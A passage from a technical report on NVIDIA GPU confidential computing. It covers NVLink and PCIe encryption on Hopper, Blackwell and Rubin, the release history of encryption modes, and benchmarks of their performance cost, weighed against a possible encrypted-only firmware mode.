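Two NVIDIA statements suggest that Hopper can encrypt NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's GPUs use AES-GCM "across all its ingress and egress paths". When NVIDIA announced Protected PCIe mode for eight-GPU Hopper servers, it listed "NV Link encryption removed: To improve performance" among the changes, which suggests that an earlier version had included it.

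The white paper's claim about all paths cannot be true of every mode, because the same document describes NVLink traffic in Protected PCIe mode as unencrypted. The claim appears in a passage about someone tapping the PCIe wires. It fits the single-GPU mode much better, since GPUs in that mode do not exchange data with one another and a tenant's data can leave the GPU only over PCIe.

In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer wrote that NVLink encryption on Hopper had "huge overheads" and asked what had changed. A respondent wrote that the Protected PCIe mode "does not support encryption at all", which must refer to NVLink because the mode does encrypt PCIe. The respondent attributed Blackwell's better performance to cryptographic hardware in NVLink that works at or near the link's full speed.

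NVIDIA most likely planned or tried a slower encryption method that used Hopper's copy engines, then dropped it. If Hopper's NVLink had contained full-speed encryption circuits, turning them off would have gained little performance. NVIDIA has never described such circuits in Hopper. In another thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a respondent confirmed that a physical attack could expose NVLink data and called the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

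The same respondent thought such an attack would be difficult. NVLink is NVIDIA's own technology, so equipment for reading it is probably scarce, and an attacker would also have to modify the circuit board. This somewhat supports exempting NVLink from an encrypted-only rule inside one Hopper server, because an owner trying to attach unapproved devices to the link would face similar obstacles. However, Protected PCIe mode would not help with larger NVLink networks, because NVIDIA's release notes limit it to air-cooled servers in which all eight GPUs and four switches belong to one virtual machine.

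NVLink encryption is in use on Blackwell. When the customer in the first thread tried to run a confidential virtual machine with eight B200s, NVLink did not appear, and the customer was told that support would come in a later release. A forum user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with "full NVLink encryption" under version 590 of the driver. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* lists the feature for servers with up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs (the B300 is a later Blackwell model). The B200's encryption circuits were therefore already in customers' servers before NVIDIA released the software to use them.

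Whether a guarantee processor could control these links also depends on how their encryption keys are managed. The customer found no public documentation of Blackwell's NVLink encryption, and NVIDIA has not explained how the GPUs agree on their NVLink keys or whether the switches hold copies. If the GPU's firmware manages the keys, an update might let the GPU get them from a guarantee processor instead, but if fixed circuits generate them, firmware might be unable to change their source.

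### Encrypting GPU-to-GPU copies on Hopper

Hopper has another way to protect data passing between GPUs. Gu and colleagues describe how it could work using the AES circuits in the copy engines. The sending GPU encrypts a block of data and writes it to the small part of its memory outside the protected region. The receiving GPU copies the encrypted block over NVLink, then decrypts it into its own protected memory. The data stays encrypted as it crosses NVLink, even though the link has no encryption circuits. Each pair of GPUs would need its own keys, and an eight-GPU server has 28 pairs.

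This method would probably be slow. NVIDIA has not published how fast the copy engines can encrypt, and Gu and colleagues did not measure it. Transfer speeds between the CPU and GPU in CC mode do not show the limit either, because the CPU encrypts its side in software and is usually the bottleneck.

The engines' original purpose gives a rough idea. They encrypt data for PCIe, which carries up to 64 gigabytes a second in each direction on an H100. NVLink carries 450. If NVIDIA made the AES circuits only as fast as PCIe requires, encrypted copies would run at about one-seventh of NVLink's speed:

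64 ÷ 450 = 0.14

Sending 10 gigabytes would then take 156 milliseconds instead of 22. The circuits may be faster than this, but the extra copying would add time.

Training software would need changes too. GPUs normally combine their results by running small programs that read and write other GPUs' memory directly over NVLink. In CC mode, a program that has used protected memory cannot then read or write outside it, so these exchanges would fail. The software would have to have the copy engines move the data each time, and wait for them to finish before adding up the results.

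An encrypted-only update for Hopper could therefore impose this slowdown instead of disabling or exempting NVLink. NVIDIA's single-GPU mode already prevents GPUs from communicating with one another. That may be acceptable for running a model that fits on one GPU, but not for training a large model.

### Inline PCIe encryption

Blackwell has a second way to encrypt PCIe, which would remove the need for a bounce buffer. With Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), circuits at each end of the PCIe link encrypt and decrypt the traffic as it passes. A companion standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), governs when a confidential virtual machine trusts a device enough to let it access private memory directly. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for a protected area such as a confidential virtual machine.)

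This requires support throughout the server. The CPU needs Intel's TDX Connect or AMD's SEV-TIO, which extend each company's memory protection to attached devices. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must be able to pass the encrypted traffic through. The operating system, GPU driver and GPU firmware must also support the feature. A GPU firmware update could supply only one of these pieces.

NVIDIA's white paper is inconsistent about whether customers can use inline encryption yet. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it in one place as an alternative that works with "supported firmware and driver releases", and in another as a future feature. Gu and colleagues found from the release notes for driver 590 that both Hopper and Blackwell still supported only bounce-buffer transfers. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026, and its developers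 planned to add more. NVIDIA offers inline encryption only for Blackwell, so Hopper would have to keep using the bounce buffer.

IDE could suit a guarantee processor better than the bounce buffer does. It protects control traffic as well as data, so it would cover the kind of information that Gu and colleagues found exposed on the H100. It is also an industry standard, so another company could build a security chip with a compatible PCIe port. But NVIDIA's documents describe using IDE only between a GPU and a CPU, and they do not establish that a B200 would accept another chip in the CPU's place.

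### Grace-based racks and Rubin

NVIDIA sells many of its GPUs attached to Grace, an Arm-based CPU it designed. The GH200 combines Grace with a Hopper GPU, while the GB200 and GB300 use Blackwell GPUs. The largest common form of the GB200 and GB300 is a rack, which in the GB300 version joins 72 GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs. In these systems, the CPU and GPU communicate over NVLink-C2C, a short-range version of NVLink, instead of PCIe.

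The evidence on whether these systems support CC mode is mixed. Supermicro, a server maker, lists both the eight-GPU B300 server and the GB300 rack as products with NVIDIA's confidential computing in the title of its marketing page *Secure AI*. The forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* provides some indirect evidence. The GB10, a small Grace–Blackwell chip for desktop computers, does not support confidential computing. When a customer asked whether this was true of all Grace–Blackwell chips, including the GB200, the reply was that it was "specific to the GB10".

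Neither source explains how to turn the mode on in a Grace rack, which firmware it needs or which links it encrypts. NVIDIA's published requirement for Hopper and Blackwell is a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and Grace has neither. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a compatibility list for one type of confidential deployment, includes the H100, H200 and B200 but no Grace-based system. The list is not conclusive, because it also omits the B300, on which NVIDIA has run CC mode.

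The Blackwell GPUs in GB200 and GB300 racks probably have the same type of NVLink encryption circuits as the B200 and B300. But the firmware would need to manage keys for 72 GPUs instead of eight and protect the connection to the Grace CPU, and NVIDIA has not documented a release that does either. Exempting NVLink from encryption would leave 72 GPUs exchanging readable data in each rack, compared with eight in a B200 or B300 server.

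According to NVIDIA's product page, its next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing across the whole rack, covering 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs (the successor to Grace) and the links between them, including NVLink-C2C. VentureBeat gives the rack's total NVLink bandwidth as 260 terabytes a second, twice that of the previous generation. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that NVIDIA also planned an eight-GPU version for servers with Intel or AMD CPUs. NVIDIA presents rack-scale protection as new with Rubin, which is further reason to doubt that Grace racks already have it.

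### Chips for China and the position link by link

The H800 and H20 are Hopper GPUs that NVIDIA designed for sale in China under US export restrictions. Both can run CC mode, so NVIDIA did not remove the encryption hardware from either chip. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list a minimum VBIOS version of 96.00.5E.00.02 for the H800 and 96.00.D0.00.06 for the H20, but they list these chips only for the single-GPU mode. The requirements for Protected PCIe list a general firmware package for eight-GPU Hopper servers and do not mention either chip.

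The same notes cover the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a GPU card without NVLink. It supports CC mode with one GPU per virtual machine and encrypts traffic to its memory chips, which sit outside the processor.

In the table, "released" means NVIDIA has issued software that uses the hardware. "Undocumented" means NVIDIA has published neither a supported configuration nor a clear statement that the hardware is missing. The entries for direct network access on Hopper, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 are based on the August 2025 release notes.

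| Chip or system | Link to the CPU | Inline PCIe encryption | NVLink between GPUs | Direct access by a network card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Hardware present, released | Absent | Encryption circuits apparently absent; readable in Protected PCIe mode | Unavailable in CC mode |
| H800, H20 | Hardware present, released for single GPUs | Absent | Encryption circuits apparently absent; Protected PCIe support undocumented | Unavailable in CC mode |
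| B200 | Hardware present, released | Hardware present, not released as of driver 590 | Hardware present, released for up to eight GPUs | Unavailable in CC mode |
| B300 | Hardware present, released | Undocumented for this model | Hardware present, released for up to eight GPUs | Undocumented |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Hardware present, released for single GPUs | Undocumented for this model | No NVLink | Unavailable in CC mode |
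| GH200 | Undocumented (NVLink-C2C) | Does not apply to the CPU link | Encryption circuits apparently absent | Undocumented |
| GB200, GB300 racks | Undocumented (NVLink-C2C) | Does not apply to the CPU link | Hardware probably present, release undocumented | Undocumented |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Protection announced (NVLink-C2C) | Does not apply to the CPU link | Protection announced for all 72 GPUs | Undocumented |

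## The release record: encryption modes switched on after chips were sold

Between July 2023 and January 2026, NVIDIA released four encryption modes for GPUs that customers already had, two for Hopper and two for Blackwell. It had earlier tried something similar on Ampere, the generation before Hopper. These releases give some idea of how long an encrypted-only update might take and how much work it would leave to owners. They are a less useful guide to making encryption compulsory, because owners could ignore these modes or turn them off.

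### Ampere Protected Memory

Ampere GPUs already had a feature for protecting films. When a GPU plays a copy-protected film, it holds the decrypted frames in its memory, where other software might copy them. NVIDIA therefore keeps the frames in a "video protected region". A secured display circuit can read them and send them to the screen. If any other part of the GPU reads from the region and then tries to write outside it, the attempt triggers a fault.

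A few NVIDIA engineers realised that the same rule could protect a customer's data during a computation. New firmware let an Ampere GPU set aside a protected area of memory, and only SEC2, one of the GPU's internal security processors, could copy data out of it. SEC2 encrypted the data first. The rest of the chip could work on the data but triggered a fault if it tried to write outside the area. NVIDIA called this Ampere Protected Memory, built a proof of concept and invited users to try it in a private preview on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

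The firmware kept data confidential, but it did not keep code confidential or protect the integrity of data or code. If a hospital had used it to analyse scans on a rented GPU, the cloud operator could not have read the scans, but might have read the analysis program, or tampered with the program or the scans to make the results wrong.

Closing those gaps required new circuits. NVIDIA's engineers asked for the features late in the H100's hardware development, and the design teams managed to fit them in. One addition was the firewall around the GPU's control registers, which Gu and colleagues later tested. It was probably essential for integrity, because a host that can write to those registers can interfere with a running program. Attestation depends on an on-chip root of trust and a start-up process that measures the firmware it loads, and according to NVIDIA, Hopper was the first generation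 with both.

Firmware could thus put Ampere's circuits to a use that nobody had designed them for, but it could not replace missing circuits. Few outsiders would have guessed from a list of Ampere's features that film protection could be turned into confidential computing. Hopper and Blackwell may also be more adaptable than their public documents suggest.

However, the H100 is a weaker precedent than it first appears, because NVIDIA had planned CC mode before it made the chips and only finished the software later. An encrypted-only mode would be added without having been part of the original design, as Ampere Protected Memory was, although Hopper and Blackwell have far more of the necessary hardware than Ampere did.

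### CC mode on the H100

H100 systems went on sale in about October 2022, but customers could not use CC mode until NVIDIA had written new secure firmware, added encrypted paths to its CUDA driver and set up the attestation checks. Early access began in July 2023, about nine months after the first sales, and the general release followed in February 2024. NVIDIA's engineers had wanted the time between the two releases to improve performance and let security problems come to light. NVIDIA listed faster performance and a hardened driver as the main improvements in the general release.

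The H100's CC mode therefore became generally available about 16 months after the chip first went on sale, even though the chip's circuits were built for it. Petrie's best case for licensing firmware was deployment within a year. That looks optimistic for an encrypted-only mode, which would need changes to more of the chip's firmware than a licence check would. But NVIDIA could reuse much of the code it wrote for CC mode.

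The general release also had gaps that would matter if owners could not turn the mode off. According to the release notes (NVIDIA, 2024), it supported only one GPU per virtual machine, and assigning more would produce "undefined behavior". The notes also list key rotation, the replacement of encryption keys during a session, as missing, so a copy engine could eventually run out of unused counter values. Transfers would then fail, the application would crash, and the user would have to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

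NVIDIA appears to have added key rotation to Hopper's single-GPU mode by August 2025. Its release notes from that month still list the feature as unsupported in Protected PCIe mode and on Blackwell. An encrypted-only mode would need key rotation for training runs lasting months.

### H100 owners with an old VBIOS

Some H100s needed new start-up firmware (VBIOS) before they could run CC mode. In the thread *Firmware update on H100 GPU* on NVIDIA's developer forum, two owners reported having VBIOS version 96.00.30.00.01, but the deployment guide they were following required at least 96.00.68.00.00. One follow-up post reported that the hardware vendor had supplied the latest VBIOS. A respondent confirmed that this was the correct solution and said owners should coordinate all VBIOS updates with their vendors.

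The minimum required version differed between editions of the guide. A February 2024 revision of *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023) set it at 96.00.5E.00.00. These version numbers are hexadecimal, which uses the letters A to F as extra digits, so 30, 5E and 68 stand for 48, 94 and 104. The two owners' boards were too old under either edition.

This small case is directly relevant to an encrypted-only mode because the code that keeps links closed at start-up would have to be in the VBIOS. NVIDIA and server makers can already deliver a new VBIOS to boards in the field. It is unclear from the thread how many H100s were affected, or whether CC mode worked on these boards afterwards.

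It also shows how much the process depends on the owner's cooperation. The owners noticed the problem, asked for help and got the new VBIOS from the company that sold them the hardware. NVIDIA did not send it to the boards directly, so an owner could have avoided the update by doing nothing.

By August 2025, the minimum firmware version for running CC mode with NVIDIA's current software had risen to 96.00.D9 (D9 is hexadecimal for 217) on the H100 and H200. An owner who had installed the minimum version for the 2024 release would have had to update again.

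### Protected PCIe mode

Hopper owners had to wait longer to protect all eight GPUs in a server. *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) dates the first multi-GPU instructions to 25 February 2025 in its revision history, more than two years after the H100 went on sale. According to NVIDIA, Protected PCIe mode required version 570 of the driver and version 1.7.0 of the firmware package for eight-GPU Hopper servers.

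With the previous package, version 1.6.0, turning a server's power off and on made a GPU or an NVSwitch more likely to disappear from the PCIe connection, and the operator had to reboot the server to get it back. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* recommends version 1.7.0 for Protected PCIe mode to avoid this problem.

Because the mode was optional, a cautious owner could have waited for the corrected version. A compulsory update would remove that choice, and owners might not be able to go back to earlier firmware, since NVIDIA already rules out some downgrades on Hopper.

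### B200 releases

NVIDIA began shipping production Blackwell GPUs around the start of 2025. Its August 2025 release notes announced that CC mode was generally available on the B200, but only for one GPU per virtual machine, a limit NVIDIA called temporary.

A white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, published the same month, described a Blackwell mode in which up to eight GPUs could share a virtual machine and exchange encrypted data over NVLink. It used the present tense, although the release notes did not yet list the mode as supported. That gap explains why NVLink was missing in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, where a user later reported success with driver 590.

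NVIDIA's documents support the user's report. Nertney added Blackwell to the deployment guide on 7 January 2026. The April edition, which changed only some terminology, lists multi-GPU B200 systems as supported. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers Reference Architecture, a tested set of software for running protected AI programs, list them too. Eight-GPU encryption therefore probably reached customers between August 2025 and early January 2026, about a year after the first B200s.

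The software release that enabled NVLink encryption on the B200 is the closest precedent for an encrypted-only update, because the chip already had the encryption circuits and needed only new software to use them. But owners had to choose to install the software and turn encryption on, and they kept control of the setting.

### How an administrator switches the mode

One bit in an EEPROM, the small memory chip on each GPU board, controls whether the GPU starts in CC mode. An administrator can change the bit from the host with NVIDIA's command-line tool, or remotely through the server's management controller.

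Suppose an administrator wants to turn the mode on for one H100:

1. The administrator runs the tool with the option "set-cc-mode=on". The bit changes, but the GPU continues to run as before.
2. The tool resets the GPU. As it restarts, the GPU's firmware erases leftover data from its memory and registers.
3. The firmware sets up a firewall around the protected memory, then opens the PCIe link.
4. The driver in the tenant's confidential virtual machine agrees on session keys with the GPU and obtains an attestation report.
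5. The tenant checks the report and marks the GPU as ready. Until then, it accepts no work.

CC mode stays on after a power failure because the bit that sets it is retained. To turn it off, the administrator runs the same command with "off" instead of "on" and resets the GPU again.

The tool also has a "devtools" setting for programmers measuring their software's performance. It uses the same encrypted paths but relaxes some protections. The attestation report identifies a GPU in this state, and the GPU fails the standard check. An encrypted-only update would have to deal with this setting as well as "off".

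Protected PCIe mode has a separate setting, and a GPU cannot use both modes at once. On an eight-GPU Hopper server, the administrator must change it on all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches. Hailu's *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* gives a short script that changes the setting on every NVIDIA device in the server and can also turn the mode off.

Nertney wrote in the 2024 revision that an H100 could change modes only through "a privileged call" from the host. The 2026 edition repeats this for Blackwell and adds that the tool cannot change the mode if the host uses its own secure boot, which checks the server's operating system and is separate from the GPU's. In that case, Nertney advises administrators to turn off the host's secure boot or run the tool from inside a virtual machine.

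NVIDIA has repeatedly enabled inactive hardware in chips it had already sold, but none of these releases removed the option to turn it off. An encrypted-only update would have to ignore the bit that controls this setting or prevent anyone from clearing it.

### What else owners had to change

Besides new GPU firmware, each release required a newer driver and usually a different version of Linux on the host. Many owners also had to change the server's BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. The intervals in the table start in about October 2022 for the H100 and around the start of 2025 for the B200.

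| Mode | Release | Time after first sales | NVIDIA driver | GPU or server firmware | Host system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one GPU, early access | July 2023 | About 9 months | 535.86 | VBIOS 96.00.5E.00.01 | AMD CPU, test version of Linux 5.19, updated BIOS |
| H100, one GPU, general release | February 2024 | About 16 months | 550.54.15 | VBIOS 96.00.5E.00.00 | AMD or fifth-generation Intel Xeon CPU, modified Linux 5.19 or 6.2 |
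| Hopper, eight GPUs (Protected PCIe) | Early 2025 | More than 2 years | 570 | Hopper package 1.7.0 | Ubuntu 25.04, or 24.04 with patches |
| B200, one GPU | August 2025 | About 8 months | 580.65.06 | Blackwell package 1.2.0 | Linux 6.11 for AMD, modified 6.12 for Intel |
| B200, eight GPUs | By January 2026 | About a year | 590 | Listed separately by NVIDIA | Ubuntu 25.10 |

Setting up the host has become easier. In early 2024, the administrator of an AMD server had to download the source code of a special Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), apply two patches from NVIDIA, then build and install the kernel. Nertney also gave instructions for updating the AMD processor's security firmware if it was too old. By 2026, a standard release of Ubuntu included the necessary kernel support.

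The remaining steps are considerable. Nertney tells administrators to set or check ten BIOS options on Intel servers, and Hailu lists nine of them. Administrators must also keep NVIDIA's driver from loading on the host, because it has to run inside the confidential virtual machine. A company that runs its training software directly on the host would therefore have to move that software into virtual machines. For eight B200s, administrators also install Fabric Manager, NVIDIA's software for managing NVLink connections, and change one of its settings.

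Server makers add their own stage, testing particular combinations of server, firmware and driver. Lenovo tested one Intel server with Hopper firmware 1.7.0 and driver 570.172.08, and one AMD server with firmware 1.8.1 and driver 580.105.08. In March 2026, Hailu corrected the VBIOS version that the guide listed for one of these combinations. Such a mistake is minor when an owner is setting up an optional feature, but it could be serious if a GPU would not work without the right version.

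An encrypted-only mode might avoid most of the BIOS and kernel changes, since a guarantee processor that held the keys might not need a confidential virtual machine. Owners would still need a new VBIOS and driver, and NVIDIA would still have to test them with many kinds of server.

### How many owners turned the mode on

NVIDIA has not published how many owners use CC mode. When it announced the general release for the H100, it cited the "overwhelming success" of early access but gave no number of customers or GPUs. The guides and release notes show which systems can run the mode, but that is weak evidence of how many actually run it.

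Owners have several reasons to leave the encryption mode off besides losing direct network access to GPU memory. According to NVIDIA's operations guide (2025), the mode also does not support Multi-Instance GPU, which divides one GPU among several users, or Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs share a GPU efficiently. A cloud company that rents out fractions of GPUs would lose part of its business by turning the mode on.

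NVIDIA also requires owners using its reference architecture to configure every GPU on a host for confidential computing (CC), so they cannot try the mode on just one or two. Large training runs often depend on direct network access to GPU memory, so most of the GPUs used for them probably run with CC mode off.

NVIDIA may be able to roughly count the GPUs on which owners have turned on the mode. The usual attestation procedure uses an NVIDIA server to check whether a GPU's certificate is still valid, so the company could record which GPUs are checked. The count would miss GPUs in facilities without an internet connection, where owners can check attestation reports locally, and GPUs whose owners turned on the mode but never checked a report.

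## Benchmarks: what encrypted links cost running systems

No one has built an encrypted-only link mode, so there are no benchmarks of one. The nearest evidence comes from tests of NVIDIA's CC mode. On Blackwell GPUs, the mode reduced throughput by as little as 1% when well-tuned software ran a trained model, by roughly 10–50% with ordinary software, and by 10–30% in training. Almost all of the loss came from moving data and commands across links and from features that CC mode turns off. Arithmetic barely slowed. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed 96,000 consecutive matrix multiplications on a B300, which took 7.03 seconds with the mode off and 7.04 seconds with it on.

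### The Blackwell tests

On their eight-GPU B200 server, Asad and Grunseid kept the same disks and model files for each comparison and rebooted between runs. An early run without a reboot had shown a 16% loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. They ran most settings once, with noise of about two percentage points, and repeated the most important one five times in each mode, in two sessions.

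In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) tested eight B300s and compared them with eight H200s, a Hopper model with more memory than the H100. They generally ran each setting once per mode. Yin and Wang tested an eight-GPU B300 server and two RTX PRO 6000 cards, also with single runs.

All six authors work for confidential-computing companies (Confidential.ai, Tinfoil and Phala). This gives them a commercial reason to prefer low overhead figures, although Tinfoil and Phala published some very high ones.

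NVIDIA sells the GPUs and has the same interest. It advertised "98% of performance" based on its own test of a B300 server, but the server lost 2% or less in only two of the 14 settings reported. The average loss was 3.9%. NVIDIA also left an optional feature for faster GPU-to-GPU communication out of the baseline, so the results may understate what a fully tuned server would lose.

### Running a finished model

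A language model reads the whole prompt at once, then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The table compares tests of this process, called inference. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used programs for running it. The last row comes from an older study, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024).

| Study | GPUs | Model and software | Throughput lost in CC mode |
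|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, modified SGLang | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, modified SGLang | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, modified SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 server | Several models, mainly vLLM | 13–27% |
| Verma and Drean | One B300 | Gemma 4 31B, unmodified vLLM | 11–22% |
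| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, unmodified vLLM | 30–48% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 or H200 | Three models, vLLM | Up to 9% |

Software accounts for most of the spread. After each step, the GPU sends the token it has chosen back to the CPU. Inference software normally queues this tiny copy and prepares the next step while the copy runs. In CC mode, the copy makes the CPU thread wait, so the next step starts late and the GPU sits idle. In the Qwen3-8B test with 64 simultaneous requests, Asad and Grunseid saw GPU utilisation fall from 74% to 57%.

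The fix is to have a separate CPU thread do the waiting. With this and a few other changes, the loss on a single B200 running a larger model fell below 1% at most settings. Verma and Drean measured only about 1% added delay per token with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference program, which NVIDIA had already adapted, so the two studies agree fairly well when the software is comparable. On a B300, Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss by changing one setting and up to 92% by adding the extra thread, but they had to return the server before they could repeat the second result.

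The slowdown is also proportionally larger when the server does less work at once, because many of the added delays are the same for a small step as for a large one. With Kimi K2.6 spread over eight B300s, Verma and Drean found that CC mode added 118% to the delay per token when the server handled a single short request, but 49% when it handled 32 long requests at once. These percentages look worse than the losses in the table partly because they measure added delay rather than lost throughput. A 100% increase in delay per token can be the same slowdown as a 50% loss of throughput.

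Longer answers reduce the throughput loss further. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4% with 256-token answers and 1.1% with 2,048-token answers. Reading a prompt requires large exchanges between GPUs, and the GPUs have to wait for them. The exchanges for each generated token are much smaller.

Losses also shrank with model size in Zhu and colleagues' tests on Hopper GPUs. On an H100, a model with 8 billion parameters lost about 7%, while one with 70 billion had no measurable loss. But the larger model ran in a compressed format at only 2.5 tokens a second, so almost any fixed delay would have been negligible compared with the time the GPU was already taking.

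Overhead is proportionally larger on faster GPUs. According to Yin and Wang, the same vLLM software lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. Each new generation does the arithmetic faster but leaves the fixed overhead unchanged, so the low Hopper figures from 2024 are a poor guide to Blackwell.

The high figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from single runs. Verma and Drean give two values, 52% and 46%, for the share of throughput Kimi K2.6 kept on eight GPUs with one request, perhaps because the prompts differed. Errors of this size could not explain the gap between 3% and 48%.

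### One decode step, command by command

A GPU program consists of many small routines called kernels, and the CPU normally sends a command to launch each one. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second) per launch on a single B200 with CC mode off, and 15.7 µs with it on. CC mode therefore adds about 12 µs to each launch, however much work the kernel does.

To see how this adds up, they wrote a test program that imitates one step of token generation, with 36 layers and about 181 launches. They ran it both with the CPU sending each launch separately and with a CUDA graph, a recording of the whole sequence that the CPU can start with a single command.

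| How the CPU launches the step | CC mode off | CC mode on | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs (140%) |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs (3.6%) |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown in the first row to the 12 µs launch cost. Their own numbers do not quite support that:

181 × 12 µs = 2,172 µs

An extra 12 µs per launch accounts for 2,172 µs, or 58%, of the added 3,714 µs. Each launch would have to take about 20.5 µs longer to account for all of it. The other 1,542 µs must still be related to separate launches, since nearly all of the added time vanished when the program used a graph. Perhaps launching a real kernel adds more time than launching the minimal one used to measure the 12 µs.

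The simple formula was more accurate on real software. vLLM cannot record a whole step as one graph, so it still sends about 185 commands per step. At 12 µs each, the formula predicts 2.2 milliseconds of added time. With eight requests at once on a 9-billion-parameter model, the measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, which lengthened a 4.5-millisecond step by half. With more requests, the step takes longer but the delay stays the same, so Asad and Grunseid expect the overhead to fall towards 15%.

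Launches take even longer when several GPUs work together. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 µs per launch with eight B200s in one confidential virtual machine. Verma and Drean also found that the overhead roughly doubled when they moved from one GPU to several on Blackwell, but not on Hopper. They could not explain the increase, but thought most of the time was spent preparing for encryption rather than encrypting.

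### The cost of the bytes themselves

Encryption also slows large transfers by an amount that depends on the link, and the slowdown is severe between CPU and GPU. Yin and Wang measured 55 gigabytes a second going into a B300 with CC mode off and 11 with it on. On an H200, the rate fell from 55 to 10. The ceiling is about the same on both generations, which suggests that the bottleneck is on the CPU side of the link, where software does the encrypting.

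Yin and Wang tested this by disabling the CPU's special instructions for AES. Disabling all of them cut combined two-way traffic from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes a second, but disabling only the widest and fastest versions cut it by just 3.4%. The CPU therefore needs hardware support for AES, but faster AES alone would hardly raise the limit. The main constraint is the way NVIDIA's software handles its secure channels. Each program gets a small, fixed share of them and has to send its copies one after another. When Yin and Wang divided the transfers among many separate programs, they reached 34 gigabytes a second into the GPU and 40 out of it.

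Sending 32 bytes from a B300 to the CPU took 17 µs with CC mode off and 40 µs with it on. At 10 gigabytes a second, transferring 32 bytes would take only about 0.003 µs, so nearly all of the measured time is fixed overhead that doesn't depend on the size of the copy.

A slow CPU link matters a great deal when a model is loading, but may not matter much once the model is running, because its weights stay in GPU memory. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took 287 seconds to load in CC mode with the usual loader, and 8.4 seconds with one that Yin and Wang redesigned to use several secure channels at once.

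### Encrypted NVLink

Measurements show that link encryption moderately reduces performance on Blackwell, although the respondent in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* expected no loss. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that bandwidth fell by 11–12% when copy engines moved the data and by 18% when ordinary GPU programs did. They report a 10% loss for the group operations that AI software uses to combine results, but their raw figures show larger losses. Bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second (16%) for adding up results across GPUs, and from 149 to 130 (13%) for exchanging different data between every pair of GPUs.

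Small messages slowed down far more. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 µs, up from 3.7 µs, or almost four times as long. Most of that increase probably doesn't come from encryption. Verma and Drean found that CC mode added 10–15 µs to each small exchange on Blackwell and 9–13 µs on Hopper, even though Hopper's NVLink traffic is unencrypted. They attribute the delay to setup work in NVIDIA's firmware, which outsiders cannot inspect.

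| GPU-to-GPU traffic (Verma and Drean) | B300, NVLink encrypted | H200, NVLink readable |
|---|---|---|
| Time added to each small exchange | 10–15 µs | 9–13 µs |
| Bandwidth kept on large transfers | 89% | 94% |

Encryption causes only part of Blackwell's bandwidth loss, since the H200 lost 6% without it. If Blackwell's other overheads are similar, encrypting the bytes accounts for about five percentage points of the loss.

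The fixed delay applies to every exchange between GPUs. A model with 60 layers that combines results across GPUs twice per layer needs 120 exchanges for each token. At 10 µs of delay per exchange, CC mode adds 1.2 milliseconds per token. Using fewer GPUs per model reduces the slowdown. With Kimi K2.6 and one request at a time, Verma and Drean measured 59% of normal throughput on four GPUs and 46% on eight.

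Hopper has no circuits for NVLink encryption, so its GPUs would have to encrypt messages some other way. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, examined the overhead this might add. They trained models on four GPUs, each holding its own copy. After computing its part, each GPU passes results around a ring, which takes six steps with four GPUs. At every step, the sender must encrypt the data and the receiver must decrypt it.

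On average, training took 8.68 times as long as without encryption. The worst case, the language model GPT-2-XL, took 41.6 times as long. Combining many small messages into fewer large ones brought that down to 3.03. These numbers are a rough guide, because Verma and Drean say that what appears to be the same study used emulated drivers instead of NVIDIA's real ones. But they fit the earlier estimate that encrypted copies on Hopper might run at a seventh of NVLink's speed. They also suggest that forcing encryption onto Hopper's NVLink would make the chips uneconomic for large training runs.

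### Training on one server

Both Asad and Grunseid and Verma and Drean tested training on eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid report a cost of 10–13%, which is mostly the added time per step. The throughput lost is slightly lower. A step of their 41-billion-parameter model took 13.95 seconds with CC mode off and 15.8 with it on:

1 − 13.95 ÷ 15.8 = 0.117, or 11.7%

A 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, lost 10%. The first model lost 19.4% when trained with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit version even with CC mode off, so this loss may not be typical of well-tuned 8-bit training.

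Verma and Drean fine-tuned existing models, meaning they trained them further on a new task. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters.

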